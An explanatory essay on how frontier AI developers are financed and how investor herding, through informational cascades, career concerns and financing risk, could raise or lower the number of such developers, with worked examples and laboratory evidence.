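# Investor Herding and the Number of Frontier AI Developers

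## How frontier AI developers are financed and what investor herding means

Investor herding occurs when investors make more similar choices than shared information would explain, because they observe or anticipate one another's choices. Economists have mostly studied it in stock markets, but it may also matter in the much smaller market for shares in frontier developers, the organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Several of these companies rely on investors to pay for their computing, so herding could affect how many such companies there are. People who work on AI safety care about that number because a developer with rivals close behind may give up some caution to stay ahead.

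Investor herding can reduce or increase the number of frontier AI developers, depending on what investors copy. Suppose a respected firm buys into an AI company. If other investors back the same company, they fill its next funding round and leave its rivals short of money. If they decide to invest in the field more broadly, those who find the first company too expensive will look for a similar one, and the number of developers will grow. Investors can also copy a belief about how much money such a company needs. Once they agree that nobody can compete with less than $10 billion, a founder who asks for $1 billion may get nothing, although the same belief could help several founders raise $10 billion each when capital is plentiful.

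### How a private company raises money

A company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange raises money in funding rounds. In each round, one buyer, the lead investor, negotiates a price for new shares, and the others buy on much the same terms. The rounds are usually called seed, Series A, Series B and so on.

The price of the new shares implies a valuation for the whole company. For example, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly raised about CNY105.5 billion (roughly $16 billion) in its Series B round, at a post-round valuation of about CNY615.5 billion ($91.7 billion). Subtracting the new money gives the "pre-money" valuation, CNY510 billion. Dividing the new money by the post-round valuation gives the new investors' share, 17.1 percent, which is close to the 17.3 percent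 stake that registration records show for their joint holding vehicle. A few parties negotiate such a valuation, so it carries less information than a share price that thousands of traders set every day, but later investors still look at it.

Much of the money in early rounds comes from venture capital firms, which invest on behalf of limited partners such as pension funds and university endowments. Limited partners are slow to change how much they invest in venture capital. Gompers and Lerner explained in *Short-Term America Revisited?* (2003) that a venture firm raises a new fund only every two or three years, draws down the promised money in stages, and returns the proceeds to the limited partners when it sells a holding instead of reinvesting them. An endowment that decides to put more into venture capital may therefore need several years to do so. Cutting back is just as slow. After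 the stock market fell in 1987, many institutions wanted to invest less, yet flows into venture funds kept rising until the last quarter of 1989.

The delay matters for herding because funding tends to arrive late and then overshoot. Gompers and Lerner suggested that misleading stock market signals are one cause. They observed that in some booms investors appear to value each firm "as if they were the sole firm active in a sector", ignoring how competitors will affect its revenue. Several similar companies can then each look like a good investment, even when the market has room for only one or two.

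Frontier AI developers have outgrown the traditional venture capital arrangement, in which a firm takes a large stake in a young company and a seat on its board. Accel Partners, for example, owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when it went public in 2012. *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its listing and Uber roughly $20 billion, while Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Few venture firms can invest on that scale. In 2024 Menlo Ventures used a special purpose vehicle, a fund that makes a single investment, to gather $750 million from many smaller investors and put it into Anthropic. Other people buy shares in these companies from employees or early backers on the secondary market, which gives the companies no new money.

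Corporate investors supply a large part of the rest. These are operating companies, such as cloud providers and chipmakers, that buy shares in a start-up and often sign a supply contract with it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and have contracts to provide them with computing or chips. Fried noted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its shareholders, suppliers and competitors. A corporate investor may therefore have reasons to invest that a pension fund does not share, so its stake is weak evidence that it thinks the shares are cheap.

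The last step is a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy the shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before listing, is dated 26 October. In the planned offering, Anthropic would sell new shares and some existing holders would sell theirs, but only the new shares would raise money for Anthropic. Its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, so the size of a corporate stake is a poor guide to formal control.

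### Why frontier AI needs so much capital

Frontier AI developers' main expense is computing. According to estimates in *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI.

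The final training run, the computation that produces a finished model, is a small part of what a developer spends, although public discussion often concentrates on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and only some $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 and that only the best-funded organisations would then be able to afford them.

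A company behind the frontier may need to spend much less than the leader did, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in two smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, with 22.6 percent of it on final runs, which fits the idea that followers explore less. Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3 percent on final runs, not far from OpenAI's 9.6 percent. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the estimates for each have wide error bars. Because it is uncertain how much a newcomer needs, investors may rely on one another's figures.

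Income from customers did not cover these costs at first. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion, even though most of its $8.9 billion computing bill for those months went on research. Less than a third of the bill went on serving customers, according to an estimate that Downing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In June Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, about $10 billion less than the total it had raised.

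The leading start-ups now need money mostly for future spending, so they do not use up each round as it arrives. Fried put Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion, about five times its cash. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic must pay much of this however much it sells, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave at little or no notice. A large reserve makes such commitments credible to suppliers. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Epoch AI also identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's building plans, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the first thing to limit the growth of computing.

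### Developers with outside investors and developers with a parent

OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral have relied largely on money from outside investors. So have the new AI labs that the press often calls "neolabs", which put research first and raise large sums before they have much product or revenue. Google and Meta pay for their AI work out of the earnings of their established businesses. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, which listed on the stock market in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion.

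Venture herding can directly affect only the first group. If investors lose interest in Mistral, its next round fails or shrinks, whereas Google's AI budget depends on Google's management and on how its other businesses are doing. Parent companies also spend very large sums. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected capital spending of the big cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* placed five labs at the frontier of computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic still raise money as independent companies. Some frontier developers would therefore probably survive even if investors lost all enthusiasm for AI.

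Developers can move between these groups. DeepSeek began as the project of a hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it without outside shareholders, and for some years it was the standard example of a strong lab without venture capital. In June 2026 it closed its first outside round, raising more than $7 billion. Liang put in a controlling share, and the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the leading outside backers, as Dina reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). By November its shareholders included telephone operators, a carmaker and several venture firms. DeepSeek is now among the developers that outside investors can help or hurt by providing or withholding money, though a founder with that much control is less exposed than most.

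Parent companies can also imitate one another, because their managers watch one another's spending. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that invest more than their operations bring in have to use up savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders, whose moods then begin to matter. Those lenders and shareholders still have less influence than a venture firm has over a start-up that needs funding within months.

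### Herding and common information

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, described an investor as herding if she would have invested in a project without knowing other people's decisions, but stays out when she learns that they stayed out. An investor who would have stayed out but invests because others did is also herding. They distinguished this from "spurious herding", in which people with similar problems and similar information reach similar decisions. For example, if interest rates rise suddenly, many investors will sell shares on the same day without copying one another. This is an efficient response to public news, whereas copying may be inefficient because people who copy may not use their own knowledge.

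Bikhchandani and Sharma gave three reasons why a sensible investor might copy others. First, other people's choices may reveal what they know. If enough people reason this way in turn, an informational cascade can form, in which each person rationally ignores her own information and follows those who chose before. Second, a fund manager may want to protect her career, and a mistake does it less harm when others have made the same one. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said in the Inquirer's story that few large funds want to have to say "We missed both" about OpenAI and Anthropic. Third, some people like to conform.

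They set aside a further reason as unimportant in financial markets, which is that one investor's money can directly raise the value of another's investment. This seems wrong for start-ups, or at least too hasty. A company that will need three more funding rounds is worth backing only if someone will pay for those rounds, so an early investor has to guess what later ones will do. The definition of herding used here therefore covers choices that investors anticipate as well as choices they observe.

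Investors also seem more likely to copy each other in private rounds than in the stock market. Bikhchandani and Sharma noted that every purchase of an existing share needs a seller, so the whole market cannot join a buying herd. In a funding round, the company creates new shares, so every investor can be a buyer. Bikhchandani and Sharma also doubted that stock investors learn of each other's holdings soon enough to imitate them, but someone who joins a funding round usually knows who the lead investor is and what price the lead accepted.

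The two explanations are much harder to tell apart in practice than to define. Bikhchandani and Sharma thought telling them apart might be impossible, and the abstract of the New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) criticizes older empirical work for failing to do so and calling clusters of trades herds. Frontier AI has many ambiguous cases. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly sought CNY50 billion in its second round and doubled the target because demand was strong. Investors may have followed Tencent and CATL after seeing them return, or each may have independently assessed the same models and sales prospects.

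Anthropic's funding history doesn't show clearly whether investors followed one another or judged independently. More than 20 firms turned down its early pitch, according to Anjney Midha, who did invest. They may each have judged an unusual company independently, or most may have copied the judgements of a few. Roughly 300 investors have since bought in. Public news certainly contributed to this later rush, since revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,300 percent higher than a year earlier. Herding is the part of the rush that such news doesn't explain, and a list of shareholders doesn't show how large that part is.

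### The effective number of developers

Asking whether herding leaves more or fewer developers also requires a way of counting them. A plain count treats a company with half the industry's computing and a company with a thousandth of it as equals. The effective number of developers corrects for this. Write each developer's share as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up and divide one by the total:

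N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If three developers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, and one divided by 0.38 is about 2.6. Three developers of equal size would give exactly 3. The sum of squares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is.

Investors who copy each other can lower or raise the effective number of developers, depending on which bet they copy. If the shares in the same example stand for money, the three companies have $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. Investors then bring another $50 billion. If they all copy a bet on the leader, it ends up with $100 billion of the $150 billion total, and the effective number falls from 2.6 to about 2.0. If they copy a bet on the field as a whole and give five newcomers $10 billion each, it rises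 to about 5.2. Small imitators add little to the effective number. Ten newcomers with half a percent of the total each would raise the plain count from 3 to 13 but the effective number only from 2.6 to 2.9.

The answer depends on what the shares measure. Venture funding is the easiest to add up, but it would give Google, one of the strongest developers in the world, a share of zero. Shares of computing power avoid this problem, but the data are much rougher. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit.

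## Models of herding and what they predict about the number of companies

Economists have built detailed mathematical models of two of the reasons for copying that Bikhchandani and Sharma listed: learning from what others do and protecting a career. Another model covers start-ups that need money in stages, where an investor has to guess whether later investors will follow. Most of this work concerns a decision about a single project, so using it to predict the number of companies takes some further arithmetic.

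### Investors who judge one company in turn

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something, each seeing what the earlier ones did. The model is a good fit for investors deciding whether to fund a start-up.

Suppose the start-up is equally likely to be good or bad. A share costs 50 cents and will be worth a dollar if the company is good and nothing if it is bad, so an investor should buy if she thinks the company is more likely to be good than bad. Each investor has a private signal, such as her own technical review, that is right 60 percent of the time. She sees whether earlier investors bought, but not their signals. If she thinks good and bad are equally likely, she tosses a coin.

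The first investor has only her own signal, so she follows it. Her decision therefore tells everyone what she saw.

If the first investor invests and the second also has a favourable signal, the chance that the company is good rises to 69 percent (0.36 divided by 0.36 + 0.16), and the second investor invests too. If his signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. If the first investor stays out, the same reasoning applies in reverse.

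If the first two investors disagreed, their signals cancel and the third decides as though she were the first. If both invested, she knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second was either favourable, or unfavourable with a coin toss that came up in favour of investing. The chance of two investments in a row is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for a good company and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for a bad one. If her own signal is unfavourable, the odds that the company is good are 0.48 × 0.4 to 0.28 × 0.6, a probability of about 53 percent, so she invests against her own evidence. Since she would have invested whatever her review concluded, the fourth investor learns nothing from her decision, and he and everyone after him face the same choice she did. This is an informational cascade, and in this example it starts after only two investments.

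A good company therefore has a 48 percent chance of a funding cascade after two investors and a 28 percent chance (0.4 × 0.7) of a rejection cascade. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the first two investors disagree and the next pair faces the same odds. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten investors is below 0.1 percent. Investors eventually reject about 37 percent of good companies, or 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48).

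When each investor's signal is right 60 percent of the time, a long line of investors who can copy those before them does hardly better than one investor acting alone, who would be wrong 40 percent of the time. If eleven investors pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 25 percent of the time. Better signals reduce errors, but cascades still waste information. With signals that are right 75 percent of the time, cascades go wrong in about 19 percent of cases, compared with about 3 percent for eleven pooled signals.

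Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached much the same result independently and gave an example with two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information that B is better, but the one who favours A chooses first. The second diner's information cancels out the first's, so she goes by general opinion and chooses A, and everyone else follows her. Each diner chooses sensibly, but the second harms the 98 after her by not acting on her own information. Banerjee called this the "herd externality", and it arises even though each diner bears the full consequences of her own choice.

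His formal model is closer to the choice investors face among many start-ups. Only one of countless options pays, and some people have a signal about which one it is. If people chose independently, someone in a large enough crowd would be sure to find the right option. When they can see one another's choices, there is always some chance that nobody finds it, however large the crowd. Applied to AI, this would mean that the lab with the best approach might find no backers, even in a market full of investors.

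Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the best-informed person moves first, everyone else follows, even when that person's advantage is tiny. If the first investor is right 61 percent of the time and the next hundred are each right 60 percent of the time, the hundred all copy the first, and the group is wrong 39 percent of the time. If the first investor were instead slightly less accurate than the others, the second would rely on their own judgement, which would give later investors more information and leave them better off. In venture capital, the firms with the best records often see companies early, which is the unfavourable order.

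Cascades also break easily, because so little information supports them. After a thousand people have followed the first two, the evidence is still only what the first two knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal weaker than any one person's private signal can make people start acting on their own information again. They calculated that when signals are right 75 percent of the time, releasing about ten pieces of public information along the way raises the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade from 81 to 98 percent. Frontier developers publish models that anyone can try, so a mistaken cascade about one of these developers may not last long, though it might last longer for a new AI lab with no product to test.

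### How many companies end up with money

In the model, the effect of cascades on the number of companies depends on how many backers a company needs, so cascades don't necessarily reduce the number.

Suppose 100 good and 100 bad start-ups each pitch to the same ten investors, one after another, and the investors have enough money to fund them all. If each investor follows her own signal, a good company gets six backers on average and a bad one gets four, and almost every company finds at least one. If investors copy earlier decisions, the first two both turn down 28 of the good companies and 48 of the bad ones. Nobody backs those 76 afterwards, so only 124 companies get any money.

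Now suppose a company needs seven of the ten. Without copying, about 38 good companies and 5 bad ones fill their rounds. With copying, about 63 good ones and 37 bad ones do, because early support attracts more support. The total more than doubles, from about 44 to 100.

Copying therefore reduces the number of companies funded when each needs only one willing investor, and increases it when each needs many. A seed round is nearer the first case. Bikhchandani and colleagues discussed a similar situation, in which an author submits a paper to one journal after another. One acceptance ends the search, so only a cascade of rejections can occur. A round of several billion dollars is nearer the second case, since few investors can fill it alone. The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes money is plentiful. If investors could afford only 50 rounds, copying could not lead them to fund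 100.

### When prices rise as investors buy

Critics of the cascade model have focused on its fixed price. Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that if the price moves with each purchase, the simple cascade never starts.

For example, suppose a company is equally likely to be good, and worth $10 billion, or bad, and worth nothing. Before anyone has bought, a fair valuation is $5 billion. When the first investor buys, everyone learns that her signal was favourable, and the fair valuation rises to $6 billion. A second investor with a favourable signal thinks the company is worth $6.9 billion and buys. With an unfavourable signal, he thinks it is worth $5 billion and stays out. Either way he acts on his own information, and the price adjusts to reflect it. The same is true of every later investor. Because each purchase raises the price, investors have no reason to follow the crowd.

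In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) considered this objection and another, that cascades disappear if people can choose how much to invest, because the amounts reveal what each person thinks. They argued that neither objection is devastating. They dropped the early models' assumption that investors move in a fixed order, which they considered unappealing.

The price objection seems only half right for private companies. Once the lead investor in a funding round agrees to a price, the price stays fixed, and the other investors decide whether to join knowing who the lead is. This is almost exactly the original cascade model, with the lead as the first investor.

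Whether a second investor with an unfavourable signal joins the round depends on the valuation the lead accepts. At $6 billion, which fully reflects the lead's favourable signal, he stays out, and the round accurately shows what investors think. At $5 billion he tosses a coin, and the cascade can begin. Just under $4 billion, he would want shares even with nobody to copy, because a 40 percent chance of $10 billion is worth $4 billion.

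The last of these prices may be attractive to the seller. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, analysed shares that a company sells to one investor after another when it goes public. He found that offerings succeed or fail quickly, and that companies may set a low price to rule out failure. In the example, an offering at $5 billion ends in a rejection cascade half the time, averaged over good and bad companies, while one just below $4 billion always sells out. A founder would give up about a fifth of the price to remove a 50% chance of getting nothing. The lead investor also has reason to want a low price, because it is buying. Competition between firms that want to lead tends to raise the price, and for the most sought-after AI companies this effect may well be stronger.

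The price moves between rounds, sometimes by a large multiple, and there the objection has more force. Someone who likes a company at $20 billion may not like it at $200 billion. But an investor who thinks a private company is overpriced can usually only stay away, whereas a shareholder in a listed company can sell, which publicly lowers the price. If investors learn who bought sooner than they learn who declined, a private company's price will reflect the optimists' information more than the sceptics'.

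Axelson and Makarov's *Leveraging to Lend* (2026) models a lending market in which terms can change from one meeting to the next and investors know how often others have turned a borrower down. The borrower's search resembles a founder's search for a lead investor. In the model, too many bad projects get funded, which is the opposite of a rejection cascade. Each investor and borrower agree on terms that suit the two of them, without considering that lax standards today make later investors more suspicious of anyone still looking, so standards are too low overall. The problem is worse when investors can raise outside money for each deal, as venture firms do with special purpose vehicles, because investors with that money can outbid the others, who must then raise it too or lose deals.

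Overinvestment doesn't necessarily lead to many companies, however. In *Sequential credit markets* (2026), Axelson and Makarov concluded that investors in such markets earn too much, which attracts too many investors and leaves too few people starting companies. A small advantage in skill can also give one investor first choice of the deals. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a founder can't take an accepted offer to other investors in search of a better one. The founders of the best-known AI companies surely can, so the result probably applies better to unknown founders.

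Rising prices can also affect the number of developers. When one company becomes expensive, investors may look for something cheaper, which could stop a cascade into that company and start a flow of money into its rivals.

### Copying to protect a career

The investors in the models so far all want to make money. Many investors manage other people's money and care what their clients and employers think of them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that such a manager may imitate others and ignore her own information, which can be rational for her but wasteful for society.

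Their model has two kinds of manager, able and poor, and nobody knows who is which, not even the managers themselves. Able managers receive useful signals about an investment, while poor managers receive noise. Able managers' signals tend to agree because they reflect the same reality, so an unforeseeable event misleads all of them at once. Since poor managers' signals agree only by chance, two managers who make the same choice look more able than two who make different ones.

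An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able, that able managers all see the same signal, and that it is right 80 percent of the time. Poor managers in effect toss a coin. A company is as likely to be good as bad. Manager A has invested. Manager B has an unfavourable signal and must decide what to do, knowing that people will judge her by her choice and by how the company turns out. If they take her choice as an honest report of her signal, they will put the chance that she is able at these values:

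| Manager B's choice | Company proves good | Company proves bad |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, as A did | 65% | 46% |
| Stays out alone | 13% | 53% |

B's reputation suffers little if both managers are wrong, but badly if she alone is wrong. Being right alone also helps her less than being right together, because the disagreement suggests that one of the two managers is poor. With one favourable signal and one unfavourable, B thinks the company is equally likely to be good or bad. Her reputation will average 56 percent if she invests and 33 percent if she doesn't, so she invests. Observers who understand her motives will realise that she would have invested with either signal and will learn nothing about her, so her reputation will stay at 50 percent, which is still better than 33.

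Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this result generally doesn't depend on able managers making correlated mistakes, contrary to what Scharfstein and Stein believed. If each able manager gets a separate signal, again right 80 percent of the time, B's reputation is 45 percent on average whether she invests or not, so she has no reason to imitate. But this holds only because a good and a bad company were equally likely to begin with. If people already think the company has a 60 percent chance of being good, B's average is 48 percent for investing and 42 percent for staying out, so she follows A. Managers will therefore imitate more readily when general opinion is already on one side, as seems to be the case for AI in 2026.

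In this model a manager's only reward is her reputation, so a rising price gives her much less reason to stop buying than it gives an investor in the cascade model. She might buy at a valuation she privately considers absurd if all her peers are buying.

Career worries can lead a fund manager to favour one company or a whole field, depending on whom she answers to and what they compare. If her clients ask why she doesn't own the two companies that every rival fund owns, she will buy those two. If they only ask whether she has "exposure to AI", she can buy shares in a smaller developer, which may be the only one willing to sell to her. If that investment fails, she can say that everybody was investing in AI. The model covers a single yes-or-no decision, so it cannot predict which comparison clients will make.

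### Investing only if others will follow

A start-up that will need more money later also faces financing risk, even when investors agree about its quality. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) defines this as the risk that future investors will not fund the company's next stage although its prospects have not changed. In the paper's model, no investor has private information and money is never scarce, but companies still go unfunded because each investor's decision depends on what she expects the next one to do.

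In each period the company must raise a fixed sum to keep going. It may then fail, find a buyer, or need the same sum again. Investors see a public signal about the mood of the market, which is either good or bad and tends to persist. The mood affects what a buyer will pay, because a company that cannot raise money elsewhere has to accept a worse offer.

This last step is essential because the fear that no one will follow can be correct only if it reduces today's expected return. If a bad mood threatened only the company's later rounds, an investment that was worthwhile in itself today would still be worthwhile. The next investor would reason the same way, and the fear would prove false.

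Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used one set of values for several charts, and it makes a good example if the sums are in millions of dollars. A round costs $100 million. Over the following period the company has a 50 percent chance of finding a buyer, a 20 percent chance of failing and a 30 percent chance of needing another round. A buyer pays $300 million in a good mood and $100 million in a bad one. Each mood has an 80 percent chance of lasting, and investors want a 10 percent return.

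Suppose investors expect others to pay only in a good mood. Writing W for what the investment is worth today, after its cost, in a good mood:

W = [0.5 × (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.3 × 0.8 × W] / 1.1 − 100

This gives W of about $23 million, so investors fund the company. In a bad mood the two chances swap places:

[0.5 × (0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100) + 0.3 × 0.2 × 23] / 1.1 − 100

The investment would lose about $35 million, so investors refuse, and their refusal makes everyone's expectation come true. If they had all been confident that the company would always find money, and that a buyer would therefore always pay $300 million, the investment would have been worth $50 million in either mood.

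This test sorts companies into three groups. Some are so promising that investors fund them regardless of what they expect other investors to do, and others never get funded. The survival of the companies in between depends on what investors expect of each other. This middle group grows with the size of the round, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used to explain why investors in biotechnology and clean energy worry more about financing risk than investors in consumer websites do. Frontier AI developers need far more money than biotechnology or clean energy companies.

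In the model, an investor with enough money for two rounds faces the same problem as one with enough for a single round. When the second round comes, she will pay only if the investment is worthwhile on its own, which is exactly when others would pay too. The same reasoning applies to an investor with enough for three rounds or ten. Market sentiment stops mattering only for an investor who can fund the company indefinitely from the interest on her capital. At a 10 percent interest rate, that requires $1 billion for a company that uses $100 million a period. A developer that needs $10 billion a year would need a backer with $100 billion set aside for it. Google can do something like this for its own AI work, but very few outside investors can.

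A company can instead raise several years' money at once, which lets it get through a bad period. Anthropic's reserve of more than $130 billion is a very large example. Investors who provide this much at once give up the chance to stop funding the company if the first results disappoint. That chance is worth most with the most experimental companies, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that financing risk affects those companies most, and that very novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets to get through their early years.

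By this account, the number of developers should change in jumps. When investors are optimistic, every company in the in-between group gets funding, and when they turn pessimistic, those companies all lose it at once while the strongest carry on. A research-first lab without revenue is likely to be in the in-between group.

### What investors copy and how many developers result

These models describe how copying happens. They say less about what investors copy, and the number of developers depends mostly on that.

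When investors copy each other's bets on one company, money concentrates there. The cascade model predicts this when money is limited, because funding the favourite leaves less for its rivals. Financing risk adds to the concentration. If investors expect the favourite to raise its next round easily, it is the safest company to back now, and its rivals look riskier simply because investors doubt that others will fund them.

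When investors copy each other's decisions to invest in AI as a whole, more companies enter the field. The cascade reasoning applies equally to the decision to invest in AI at all, except that a rejection cascade would deprive every company in the field of funding. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2020) modeled a whole economy on similar lines, with information about a new technology's productivity scattered among investors. If their early information is optimistic and closely correlated, investors see many others investing and mistakenly conclude that the technology must be good. This leads to a boom and then a bust. During the boom, companies get funding they would not have found otherwise.

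Investors may also copy each other's beliefs about how much a company must spend to have any chance of success. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) suggested that a cascade of this kind, in favor of the strategy known as Get Big Fast, left too few internet start-ups. Such a belief can also deter founders, some of whom will never seek funding if they hold it.

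A simple formula puts the second and third effects together. Let K be all the money that outside investors are ready to give to frontier developers over some period, and F the least that one developer must spend over the same period to stay at the frontier. The number of developers that outside investors can support is at most

N = K / F

rounded down to a whole number. The figures below are invented.

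| Situation | K ($ billion) | F ($ billion) | Ceiling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Copying a bet on the field | 240 | 5 | 48 |
| Copying a belief about scale | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Both, with a modest rise in F | 240 | 10 | 24 |
| Both, with a large rise in F | 240 | 40 | 6 |

In both of the last two rows, herding quadruples the supply of money, but the ceiling doubles in one and halves in the other. The number of developers can rise if K grows by a larger factor than F, and must eventually fall if K grows by a smaller one. Knowing that investors are herding, or investing record amounts, is therefore not enough to tell whether the field will have more developers or fewer without also knowing how F has changed.

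The ceiling assumes that each developer gets exactly the minimum, which is not the case when investors copy each other's bets on one company. In the last row, if the favourite collects $120 billion, the remaining $120 billion supports three more developers at $40 billion each, making four instead of six. The effective number of developers, which accounts for their unequal sizes, is then 3. The same behaviour reduces the effective number further if K and F do not rise. If one company takes $40 billion of the original $60 billion, four others can survive on the rest, and the effective number drops from 12 to about 2.1.

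K and F also change at different speeds. An opinion about the necessary scale can spread through the venture business in weeks, while pension funds and endowments take years to change how much they give to venture firms. If F jumps from $5 billion to $20 billion while K is still $60 billion, the ceiling falls from 12 to 3. If K reaches $240 billion a few years later, the ceiling returns to 12, but some of the developers that ran out of money will have closed or sold themselves. Corporate investors can move faster than pension funds, so the delay may be shorter in AI than it once was in venture capital.

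F is the weakest part of the formula because nobody can observe it directly. It depends on what counts as the frontier, and a company slightly behind the leader may need to spend only a small fraction as much. An estimate that is too high can persist for a long time, since investors who believe it won't fund the cheap developer that could prove them wrong. It can also become true, because if every surviving company has $40 billion to spend on computing and staff, a newcomer with $5 billion has to compete with them for both, and the minimum rises.

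Developers funded by a parent company's earnings are additional to N. They still affect F, because an outside-funded company must keep up with Google's and Meta's spending whether or not its investors think that spending is sensible.

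## Experiments on copying, from student laboratories to start-up investors

Market records rarely show whether investors discard their own information, as cascade models describe, because nobody writes down what an investor thought before she learned what others were doing. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives participants their private information and can see when someone acts against it.

### Cascades among students

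Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a guessing game. In the basic version, one urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Six students had to guess which urn was in use. Each in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess, which the later students heard. A correct guess earned $2 and a wrong one nothing.

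The color of a single drawn ball indicates the correct urn two times in three. If the first two students both guess the light urn, the third should guess it too, even if she has drawn a dark ball, because two light draws against one dark draw make the light urn twice as likely. Such cascades formed in roughly 70 percent of the periods in which the early guesses made them rational. The first two draws are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both accurate with probability 4/9, so if every student reasons perfectly, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn. A student guessing alone would be wrong one time in three.

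The students had no clients to please and no later funding round to worry about, so they most likely copied because they learned from one another's guesses. A taste for conformity could produce the same behavior in this game, though.

### How much people trust their own information

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, found that people copy too little, whereas they would copy too much if conformity were the main reason. He pooled 13 cascade experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people. Because many participants faced the same situation, he could estimate how often following the others would have been the better choice. He then looked at the cases in which a person would have done better to follow others and ignore her own signal.

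People got most of these cases wrong. Weizsäcker calculated that they earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random. The average person gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, whereas someone who weighed all the evidence equally would do so as soon as the odds passed one to one.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected to how Weizsäcker estimated the payoffs. The experimenters had told participants how reliable the signals were, but Weizsäcker inferred the reliability from the signals that were drawn. In four treatments this gave the absurd result that the first person, with nobody to follow, might do better by betting against her own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true reliability instead, on a data set that was about 95 percent the same.

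They still found that people follow others too little, but the shortfall was smaller. When following was the better choice, participants followed 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's estimate. Participants gave up their own signal once it had a 61 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 68 percent in Weizsäcker's estimate. They earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid, but this isn't comparable with Weizsäcker's 53 percent, because when the best choice is often wrong, even choosing by coin toss earns well over half of what the best choice earns. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias towards one's own signal, so the smaller estimate of the shortfall seems nearer the truth.

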